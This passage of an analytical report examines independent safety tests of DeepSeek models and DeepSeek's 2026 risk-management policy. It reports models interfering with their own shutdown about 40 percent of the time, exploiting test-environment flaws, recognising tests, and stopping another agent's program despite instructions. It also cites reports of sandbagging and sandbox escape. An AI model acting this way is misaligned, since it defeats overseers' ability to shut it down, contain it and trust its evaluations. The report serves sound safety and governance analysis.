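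The capability scores also need some care because Concordia AI saw the model search directly for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving problems normally. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts, so the effect on scores may be small, but it recommends continued attention to this tendency.

When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so in at least one area they seem to have made up less than half of the loss. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reported that earlier tests by the American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

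With guardrails, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but these guardrails do not come with the downloaded weights. By November, many users may have had no access to DeepSeek's own version of the model. On 10 September, The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would redirect all V4 Pro requests to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on 14 September. Anyone who still wanted V4 Pro 0813 would then have had to run it themselves or find another host, and its safety would have depended on the guardrails they or the host supplied. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) likewise presented the results as a problem for companies that prefer to host their own models.

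The assessment did not oblige DeepSeek to do anything. DeepSeek had no published threshold for interference with shutdown when the assessment came out, so outsiders could not tell whether the company considered 40 percent acceptable. It published its policy about a week later.

### Fangcun AI's separate study

A month before Concordia AI's assessment, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described similar findings by another Beijing group. Both groups reported that a DeepSeek model interfered with its shutdown about 40 percent of the time, but they tested different models.

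| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reported or published | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| DeepSeek's role | No funding or special access | Commissioned and paid |
| Interference with shutdown | 39% | 40% |
| Lower rate, and what reduced it | 2%, with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown | 12%, with guardrails |

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The model performed better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. In one long task, however, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program.

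In the shutdown test, the model disabled the relevant software in 39 percent of cases after being warned that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2 percent after an explicit instruction, which suggests that much of this behaviour came from trying to finish the task and that the model would usually allow the shutdown if told to. Fangcun AI's researchers similarly write that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". They too warn that it often seemed to recognise the tests.

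The two studies used different models and methods, so neither replicates the other. Still, a group without funding from DeepSeek found much the same pattern as Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid. Both found improvement over earlier versions but frequent interference with shutdown. The similar results make it less likely that the fee led Concordia AI to soften its findings.

### How independent a commissioned test is

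The terms of the commission addressed the most obvious conflicts of interest. DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto them. Concordia AI also published several findings that a client would probably have preferred to leave out. Stan reported that DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

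The terms agreed with DeepSeek could not remove every incentive that might bias the results. A developer that pays for a test can choose the assessor and the model, and a consultancy that wants more work has some reason not to embarrass its clients. Concordia AI offers consulting services to organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and it wrote its guidance on open-weight models with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the comparison models. There is no sign that either relationship affected the results.

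Concordia AI bases its credibility partly on the European AI Office's choice of it as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on standards for external evaluators. The office took Concordia AI's experience in testing models into account, but the invitation was not an accreditation.

The limits of black-box access are more serious than the fee. Testing through an API, the connection through which software sends requests to a model, shows only how the model behaves as its developer supplied it. Concordia AI's own guidance for open-weight models recommends testing what an attacker could do by training the weights further. The assessment of V4 Pro 0813 did not do this, although anyone could download and modify the weights. Its finding that dangerous capabilities remain below those of leading models therefore applies to the original model and may not hold for modified versions.

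Black-box testers also cannot see a developer's internal decisions, so Concordia AI could measure V4 Pro's behaviour but could not determine whether DeepSeek had tested for severe risks before release or who could have stopped the release. Because the assessment came after the release, its findings could inform later models and users' precautions, but DeepSeek could not recall the weights people had already downloaded.

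CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose all the benchmarks for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 before it saw any results. DeepSeek's technical report had presented V4 as competitive with leading American models, but CAISI found weaker performance on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including tests of reasoning, software engineering and cyber skills. Choosing the tests in advance left CAISI less room to pick unfavourable ones, which matters because a US agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. A developer that commissions an assessment could ask the assessor to commit to its benchmarks in the same way and to test modified weights before release.

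## How DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy works

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted the 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" on its website's transparency page, explaining for the first time when it would refuse to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model's dangerous abilities with those of competitors' models and place it in one of three tiers. Models in the higher tiers must meet more conditions before anyone can download them.

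The document summarises an internal policy, and there is no record yet of DeepSeek using it to decide on a release. On 4 December, the news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. It gave no reason and described the contents from copies that social media users had saved. ChinaTechNews' later *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) treats the policy as current and does not mention a removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or may have withdrawn it. For now, outsiders know the policy from saved copies and press accounts. The most detailed account is 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), written for the technology site Zhidongxi.

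### The four risk areas

DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), the policy concentrates on harm from powerful dual-use abilities, which have both useful and dangerous applications. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them.

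| Risk area | What DeepSeek looks for |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Ability to launch attacks on a large scale |
| Chemical and biological risks | Help that makes it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use such weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion or deception that could influence large populations or people who make high-impact decisions |
| Loss of control | Behaviour that could leave people unable to steer, modify or shut down a model reliably |

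*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists the behaviours that DeepSeek includes in the last and broadest area: reasoning about itself, copying itself, improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and creating or improving other AI systems without human direction. The interference with shutdown that Concordia AI found in V4 Pro 0813 clearly belongs in this area.

DeepSeek left out some risks that Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers. None of DeepSeek's four areas covers accidents, such as a model's misjudgement in a power station's control room, or gradual damage to institutions from widespread AI use. These omissions matter little for a comparison with signatories, because DeepSeek's list is close to the severe risks that the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

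### Three questions about each model

Before deploying or releasing a model, DeepSeek promises to answer three questions in each risk area:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to use that ability?
3. Can the safeguards available for this kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

Each question has its own type of test. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists tests of capability, tendency and how well the safeguards work.

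Deception shows why DeepSeek separates the first two questions. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that can deceive people but rarely does is a different problem from one that deceives them readily. DeepSeek says risk also depends on the resources a model can use and where people deploy it. For example, the same model is more dangerous with access to a company's network than in a chat window.

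A reassuring answer to the second question should count for less when DeepSeek plans to publish the model's weights, because an attacker could then change the model's tendencies with further training. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a modified copy would behave.

### Hosted services and open weights

The answer to the third question depends on how people will access the model, so DeepSeek promises to assess its hosted service (the website and API) and its open weights separately. According to ChinaTechNews, a model approved for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for an open-weight release.

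If DeepSeek plans to publish a model as open weights, it will test the model in all four risk areas with the guardrails on its servers turned off. This matters because R1 gave far more unsafe answers to jailbreaks without its guardrails.

Testing a model without its guardrails still underestimates what an attacker could do by training the weights further. The press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention any test of retrained weights, although Concordia AI's guidance recommends one.

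DeepSeek presents these rules as a way to keep publishing weights. It restates its commitment to open weights and says that it does not regard openness itself as a risk. It argues that open weights speed up research, support economic innovation, let outsiders inspect model behavior, let users keep their data on their own machines, and make society less dependent on any single provider. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek counts defensive uses as a benefit, since security teams can run an open model locally and developers can build safety tools with it. The defensive argument is most convincing for cyber risks, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. It is harder to apply to biological weapons, because help with making a pathogen does not also provide a vaccine.

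### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns tiers by comparing a candidate model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that developers offer only through controlled access, such as an API. It makes these comparisons separately in each risk area and ignores overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre on average could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

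| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
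| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after a model is released. Removing hazardous material from the training data qualifies because its effect remains in the downloaded weights, while a filter on DeepSeek's servers doesn't cover downloaded copies. The commitment on staged releases is weaker, since DeepSeek only has to consider one.

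DeepSeek normally publishes its models' weights, but it will keep those of an L3 model private unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough from a red line. This restriction does not apply to the hosted service, so DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model through its website and API if it judged the remaining risk there to be acceptable.

It is less clear who must approve a hosted L2 model. 程 lists the ethics committee's approval as a general condition for L2, while 刘 and 赵 mention it only for publishing weights. If 刘 and 赵 are right, the committee could have no formal say over a powerful model that millions of people use through DeepSeek's app.

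The frontier reference models include only those that outsiders can use, not those that competitors keep for internal use. This could make DeepSeek's policy stricter than it looks. If leading American developers hold back their next models, the reference does not advance and DeepSeek's models reach L3 sooner.

### Red lines and remaining risk

A model's tier determines how closely DeepSeek examines it. For L2 and L3 models, the company must then use five red lines to decide whether the danger is acceptable. It takes the red lines and the E-T-C factors (environment, threat source and enabling capability) from version 2.0 of Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk framework.

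程 describes how DeepSeek plans to estimate the risk. It combines test results with a risk model, which is an account of how a particular harm could come about. It then judges how likely and how severe the harm would be, and records five things:

- the severity of the harm
- its likelihood
- the uncertainty of the estimate, and where the uncertainty comes from
- the marginal contribution, or how much risk the release adds to what already exists
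- the cumulative contribution, or how the release adds to the total risk as models accumulate

If a model can write convincing messages to trick employees into revealing passwords, the severity of the risk depends on what attackers could reach with those passwords. The likelihood depends on how many attackers would use the model and how often they would succeed. If criminals already have equally good tools, the model's marginal contribution is small. The cumulative contribution could still be significant if each new model makes such attacks a little cheaper and more common.

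DeepSeek promises not to release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities. DeepSeek would then presumably reassess the altered model.

The policy depends heavily on what DeepSeek considers a "sufficient" margin. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. This is understandable, because benchmark scores are hard to connect to a red line. But two groups of experts could study the same results and disagree, and the policy as reported gives outsiders no way to tell which group is right.

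### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. DeepSeek wants to publish the weights of a new model.

| Risk area | Candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
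| Loss of control | 41 | 52 | 64 | L1 |

Under DeepSeek's policy, the candidate's cyber score makes it L2 in that area, so the company must do a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before publishing the weights. A policy based on overall rankings would treat the candidate as an ordinary model, because its average score is about 50, six points below the open-weight reference's average.

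If a rival publishes an open-weight model with a cyber score of 65 before DeepSeek decides, the strongest open-weight score becomes 65, and DeepSeek's candidate, still at 62, becomes L1. DeepSeek then no longer needs the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although the candidate has not changed.

A two-point difference in test scores, such as 62 versus 60, could easily be due to chance, and a second round of tests might reverse the order. DeepSeek cautiously places ties in the higher tier, but the press accounts contain no mention of an allowance for measurement error. They also contain no explanation of how DeepSeek would combine conflicting results from several benchmarks. For example, a candidate might score higher than the best open model at finding software flaws but lower at exploiting them.

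DeepSeek benefits from high test scores when it advertises a model, and CAISI found that the technical report for V4 left out some tests on which the model did badly. When DeepSeek assigns a tier, however, it benefits from low scores. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose tests on which its model does poorly, or make little effort to bring out the model's full abilities. Naming the benchmarks and the reference models in advance would make this much harder.

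### Tiers that move with the competition

The main objection to DeepSeek's tiers is that a model can drop from L2 to L1, as in the example, without becoming less dangerous. If a model with a cyber score of 62 can help someone disable a hospital's network, it can still do so after a rival releases a stronger one. Under relative tiers, the least cautious developer of open-weight models decides how much scrutiny other developers' models receive.

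The effect could be large over time. Suppose that a year later the strongest open-weight model has a cyber score of 80, again an invented figure. A DeepSeek model that scored 78 would then be L1, but in the original example it would have been L3 because the frontier reference was 75. The most dangerous model of one year could become a routine release the next, without anyone showing that the world had become better at dealing with it.

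A defender of the tiers can reply that developers should judge a release by the risk it *adds*. Once attackers can download a model that scores 65, one that scores 62 gives them little they did not have. Withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model and protect almost nobody. By definition, any release that raises the highest open-weight score in its risk area is at least L2 under DeepSeek's policy and needs a red-line analysis. If every developer followed the same policy, nobody could make open-weight models more dangerous on these measures without first considering the red lines.

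That is a good argument for examining L2 models more closely than L1 models, but a weaker one for exempting L1 models from the red-line analysis. Of two models with similar scores, one may be more useful to an attacker because it runs on a cheap computer instead of in a data centre, or because it is much easier to retrain. Small additions can also add up. If ten developers each publish a model slightly weaker than the best available, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they give attackers more tools and defenders more systems to study.

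DeepSeek has partly anticipated this problem by promising to record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. But the press accounts don't mention a level of cumulative risk at which DeepSeek would stop, or any other action it would have to take based on the estimate.

The red lines could provide the missing limit, because they describe outcomes that are unacceptable even if a competitor's model can also produce them. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above. For example, experts might conclude that a cyber score of 70 is enough to cross the red line. If a rival had already published a model that scored 80, a DeepSeek model that scored 78 would be L1 and would not need the analysis that could reveal that it crosses the line.

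DeepSeek also requires an L1 model to pass the usual safety assessment, and its promise to withhold a model with unacceptable remaining risk appears to apply to every tier. How well these safeguards work depends on how strict the assessment is, which DeepSeek has not shown. The company could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis at L1 whenever the strongest open-weight model is near a red line.

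This appears to be a practical concern. Concordia AI's results would put V4 Pro 0813 at L1 throughout because its dangerous capabilities trailed those of the best open-weight models, yet it often interfered with its own shutdown. DeepSeek would have to consider this behavior under its second question, which covers tendencies, but the tiers depend on how capable a model is compared with others. A model with a worrying tendency but unremarkable abilities would therefore not automatically need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

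### The ethics committee

DeepSeek said in the same document that it had set up an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee to oversee the policy. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary.

Its most important power is to refuse an open-weight release at L2 or L3. It also supervises how staff carry out the policy, reviews major revisions, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, according to 观察者网. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model's safety to be organisationally independent of those that manage its release. This should make it harder for staff facing a launch deadline to pressure the testers.

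The committee itself is less independent, since all its regular members work for DeepSeek and some belong to teams that want models to reach customers. Outside experts attend only by invitation, and the press accounts do not report whether they can vote, what majority an approval needs or whether the committee will publish its decisions. An internal committee can still be effective if its members are willing to delay an important product. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's committee has not yet publicly faced such a conflict.

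DeepSeek plans to assess models during training, before deployment and at major updates, and to monitor their safety between assessments. If safety results are worse than expected or change suddenly, staff are to find the cause and then adjust the training data, the training method or the systems that detect harmful use. Assessment during training is especially useful for a company that publishes weights, because after publication it can no longer change the model and can only warn users and improve the next one.

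### Safeguards and licences

The policy has three layers of safeguards. The first is the model's training. DeepSeek promises to check where its training data come from, filter out unsafe material, and later train the model on labelled examples so that it responds safely. The second is the guardrails on its servers. The third is for open weights and consists mostly of documents: a model card, a technical report where appropriate, and a licence and terms of use that cover the harms in all four risk areas. After release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about its models and accept reports of problems through a published contact.

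The third layer offers little protection against a determined attacker, who can ignore a licence. It is more useful to honest companies that run the model themselves and need to know which guardrails to add.

DeepSeek may also have to change how it licenses its models. V4's MIT License does not restrict what people use the model for, so a licence that covers weapons and cyberattacks would need further terms. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep its MIT licensing. The company could publish separate terms of use alongside the MIT License, but it would then have to explain which applies when they conflict.

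DeepSeek also promises to protect its models and computing systems against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It publishes most of its weights, so this protection matters mainly before publication and for any L3 model it decides to withhold, since withholding a model achieves little if someone can steal it.

### What model cards will contain

Outsiders are most likely to notice the policy through its effect on model cards. DeepSeek promises to publish a card with every general-purpose model. Together with the technical report, if there is one, the card will contain at least the following:

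- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, size, types of input and output, and how much text it can process at once
- how people can obtain it, and under what licence
- its intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the training data, and of how DeepSeek handled personal information in them
- a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision

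The V4 card of April 2026 already covered much of this list, but not the last item, which requires the summary of results to include any tests by outsiders. If DeepSeek had applied this rule to V4 Pro 0813 after Concordia AI's assessment, the card would have had to mention findings such as the interference with shutdown.

The limits of DeepSeek's promise matter most for its strongest models. ChinaTechNews points out that the company does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Readers would learn that DeepSeek considered an L3 model safe enough to publish, and in general terms why, but not how close the model came to a red line. The model's tier is also missing from the items that 程 lists. ChinaTechNews concludes that organisations subject to rules such as the EU's AI Act may still have to test downloaded models themselves before using them in high-risk settings.

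### How the policy compares with signatories' frameworks

METR found nine common parts in the safety frameworks of twelve Seoul signatories. DeepSeek's policy has some version of almost all of them.

| Part | Signatories with it, of 12 | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Three relative tiers, and five red lines without numbers |
| Model weight security | 11 | Protection against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
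| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Safety training, guardrails, and documents and terms for open weights |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; stricter rule for L3 weights |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None reported |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | Tests without guardrails; no reported tests of retrained weights |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | During training, before deployment and at major updates |
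| Accountability | 12 | Ethics committee and separate evaluation teams; outside experts optional |
| Updates | 12 | Committee reviews major revisions; no reported timetable |

The policy meets this report's definition of a safety framework and is more complete than the frameworks of signatories that set no capability thresholds. It also covers open weights in detail.

The clearest gap is that nothing obliges DeepSeek to stop training a model. Signatories promise not to develop a model at all if they cannot keep a severe risk below the threshold. DeepSeek's reported remedies concern release, which it can handle by delaying a model, replacing it or removing its dangerous abilities. The release rules also apply only to the hosted service and open weights, so they would not cover a model that DeepSeek used solely inside the company, perhaps to help design its successor. This omission is odd because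 DeepSeek lists the autonomous creation and improvement of AI systems among its loss-of-control risks. Assessments during training might identify such a model, but the press accounts do not mention a result that would make DeepSeek stop using it.

The lack of numbers is less clearly a fault, because the Seoul text does not require numerical thresholds as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. DeepSeek's tiers could pass this test if the company named its benchmarks and reference models, since anyone could then repeat the comparison. Its red lines would probably still fail, because an outsider cannot check whether a margin in an internal record is "sufficient", and DeepSeek uses that judgement to decide whether to publish the weights of its most dangerous models.

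观察者网 raises a more basic question about how DeepSeek will grade its next important model and how much of its reasoning it will disclose. A model card would answer much of this if it named the tier in each risk area, the models DeepSeek used for comparison and the tests it ran. Withholding weights that the company would otherwise have published would also answer much of it.

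## Why DeepSeek published a policy when it did

In the months before DeepSeek published its policy, American competitors, the Chinese government, European regulators and Chinese safety researchers had each given it a possible reason to write one. The policy's wording is good evidence of where DeepSeek found its ideas, since several passages follow an EU code of practice almost phrase by phrase and the ethics committee follows Chinese rules. It is much weaker evidence of motive, because a company may borrow from a text either because the law requires it or because the text is convenient.

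### DeepSeek's own explanation

DeepSeek gives its reason at the start of the document, which the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily quoted. The company says models have become much more capable, and a growing body of research suggests the leading ones may already be able to cause large-scale harm. It wants a systematic and practical way to identify, measure and reduce this risk. 刘 reports a second aim: to manage the risks while preserving the value of open weights.

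These reasons for having a policy don't explain why DeepSeek waited until December 2026 to publish one. In September 2025 Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a report from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The scope and date of that evaluation are unknown. If the report is right, DeepSeek had some ability to test for these risks more than a year before it published its policy, but only became willing to say so publicly in 2026.

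Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies kept quiet because authorities were watching closely for threats from AI, and because talk of danger could hurt market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, contrasted them with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments to support fundraising and transparency. Both conditions may have changed for DeepSeek by late 2026. By then, Chinese officials were writing openly about loss of control, and a Yicai headline of 19 November referred to 31 investors in a very large DeepSeek funding round. But coverage of the policy does not link it to the funding, so this explanation remains a guess.

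DeepSeek did not mention regulators when it explained why it published the policy, but this is weak evidence that they played no part. When the company published an earlier document about its training data, it said it had "always prioritised AI security" and wanted to help people use its models. The South China Morning Post noted that Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry at the time.

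Most of the events that might explain the decision happened within five months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI release version 2.0 of their framework |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| September | China's cybersecurity standards committee issues a new AI safety framework |
| 16 October | Two Chinese ministries propose export controls on AI |
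| 22 October | An account linked to state media says DeepSeek has registered for overseas release |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safety measures and a pause in internal training |
| 26 November | Concordia AI publishes the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive calls for limits on the pace of AI development |
| 3 December | DeepSeek posts its policy |

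So many events happened close together that almost any explanation fits something shortly before 3 December. The dates are more useful for ruling explanations out.

### Competitors' announcements

Both 刘 and 观察者网 discuss the policy alongside announcements from American developers. On 18 November, OpenAI explained how it manages risk from training to release and disclosed that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

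The American announcements may have encouraged DeepSeek to post a finished document, but they are unlikely to have prompted the work behind it. Three days is too short to write a detailed internal policy, set up a committee to oversee it and prepare a 12-page summary, and fifteen days is barely more plausible. Concordia AI also needed time to design and run its tests for the assessment DeepSeek commissioned, so DeepSeek was probably working on severe risks before OpenAI's announcement.

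DeepSeek's policy also differs from the OpenAI and Anthropic announcements on the point where imitation would be easiest to recognise. Those companies were announcing restraint during development, while DeepSeek's policy covers the release of finished models and has no reported condition for stopping training. A company responding to the two announcements would probably have mentioned pauses, if only to explain why it did not need them.

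DeepSeek may instead have copied its competitors' older frameworks. Its policy has the same general form as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, with named risks, levels of danger and stricter safeguards at higher levels. But the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Shanghai framework also use this form. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main risk categories in April 2025, while DeepSeek made harmful manipulation one of its four, which suggests that OpenAI's framework was not the main model.

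Meta offers a closer precedent for DeepSeek's relative tiers. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which requires a comparison with the tools attackers already have. Meta also published weights at the time and faced the same problem as DeepSeek. But the comparison is obvious to any open-weight developer, so the similarity does not establish that DeepSeek borrowed the idea.

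Chinese competitors may have had more influence on the timing. 观察者网 notes that Alibaba and Tencent had also recently announced steps to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, because of the risks of releasing weights. The three developers could have acted at about the same time because they were watching one another, but also because officials had spoken privately to all three, or because each had become worried about how dangerous its own models were.

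### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The Chinese government had recently described some of the same dangers. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) updates guidance first issued in 2024 by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 prepared the update with research institutes and companies, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework, which is not law, divides risks into flaws in the technology itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society, including escape from human control.

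Two passages apply directly to DeepSeek. The first warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot update every copy. The second describes unexpected behaviour in some recent models:

- When told to shut down, a model changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on with its task.
- When it recognised a test, a model deliberately performed worse or concealed what it had done.
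- To improve its test score, a model broke out of its restricted environment and into real outside systems.

About two months later, Concordia AI reported that V4 Pro 0813 had rewritten shutdown scripts in this way. Chinese regulators had publicly identified this behaviour as a danger, which gave DeepSeek good reason to show that it had a plan, even without an order. Reuters had added to the pressure in October by reporting similar behaviour in another DeepSeek model.

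However, DeepSeek organised its policy differently from TC260's framework. The framework also covers false answers, bias, poorly documented training data, accidents with robots and foreign restrictions on chip supplies, none of which is among DeepSeek's four areas. It recommends grading risk by where AI is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A model with modest capabilities and a hundred million users could rank high under this approach and still be L1 under DeepSeek's.

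The industry ministry's plans resemble DeepSeek's policy even less. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies in July to help build a safety benchmark. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. A company preparing mainly for that benchmark would have had little reason to choose cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as its policy headings.

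In July 2025, *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argued that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. It suggested that DeepSeek's success had brought this cycle to a turning point, which helps to explain why a Chinese developer might expect more oversight. The 2026 framework fits this account only in part, because TC260 pays close attention to loss of control but still calls innovation the first priority. The analysis also predates DeepSeek's decision by more than a year.

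### The rules on ethics committees

DeepSeek's ethics committee shows the influence of Chinese regulation most clearly. China's trial measures for science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a committee of at least seven people with one chair and several vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and the same posts, and its name includes the official term "science and technology ethics", so the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence.

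The measures name AI as one of the fields they cover. An organisation in these fields must set up a committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. DeepSeek may therefore have needed a committee even without a risk policy, and may have used the same committee for the policy.

It is less certain that the committee fully complies. The measures require some members from outside the organisation, but DeepSeek's regular members all appear to be staff. Unless the press accounts are incomplete, DeepSeek would have to add outside members to comply.

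The measures also cannot explain the timing by themselves. They had been in force for three years when DeepSeek announced the committee, which Yicai Global describes as newly established. The industry ministry's August 2025 proposal for more detailed rules on AI ethics review may have reminded companies of the duty, but it came more than a year before the announcement. The 2023 measures also do not require a company to compare its models with competitors' or to withhold weights, so although DeepSeek took the committee's structure from Chinese rules, it took the committee's task from elsewhere.

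### The export-control proposal

DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to reassure the government. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, 18 days before DeepSeek posted its policy.

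The proposal distinguishes using a model from receiving the technology. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said the controls would not cover overseas access through websites, apps and APIs. They could cover licensing a model abroad or running it on foreign servers. The draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases.

DeepSeek depends on this favourable treatment because it releases its weights worldwide. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. A developer that promises to hold back its most dangerous weights gives officials less reason to do so themselves. DeepSeek's insistence that it will remain an open-weight company would also make sense as a message to foreign users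 worried about the proposal.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. An account linked to state media said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. DeepSeek published its risk policy six weeks later, so it evidently did not need a public one to register. The government could still have asked for one privately as a condition, but there is no sign that it did.

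DeepSeek treats hosted services and open weights separately, which is similar to the distinction in the export proposal, but a simpler explanation is that downloaded copies lack guardrails. The ministries want to control where Chinese technology goes, while DeepSeek wants to determine whether a model is too dangerous to publish anywhere.

### The EU code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter calls for developers to adopt a framework for managing systemic risk. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and DeepSeek chose nearly the same four for its policy.

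| Risk area | EU code | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks on a large scale |
| Weapons | Help with designing, developing, acquiring, releasing, distributing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same six steps in the same order, but only for chemical and biological weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion or deception of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Persuasion or deception of large populations or people who make high-impact decisions |
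| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same three abilities in the same order |

The two documents match most closely in their details on loss of control. The code lists self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. DeepSeek lists the same seven behaviours in the same order. Two groups working separately might choose the same four broad risks, but they are unlikely to produce identical lists of behaviours.

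DeepSeek also followed the code in attributing risk to a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the tools and access it has). It considers these factors along with the deployment environment.

DeepSeek's choice of terms also suggests EU influence. According to National Business Daily, the company notes that people call these dangers either "systemic" or "frontier" risks, and then uses "systemic". Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "frontier" in the title of its framework and "systemic" for a narrower group of social risks. DeepSeek took its red lines from the laboratory but its main term from the EU, or from someone who had already adopted it.

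DeepSeek posted a summary of an internal policy, and signatories to the EU code are likewise expected to publish a summary of their framework where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The details DeepSeek promises to include in model cards also resemble those in the code's documentation form. Its V4 card had an "Acceptable Use Policy" section in April 2026, and the EU form has an entry with that name. The company may therefore have been using European documents for some time.

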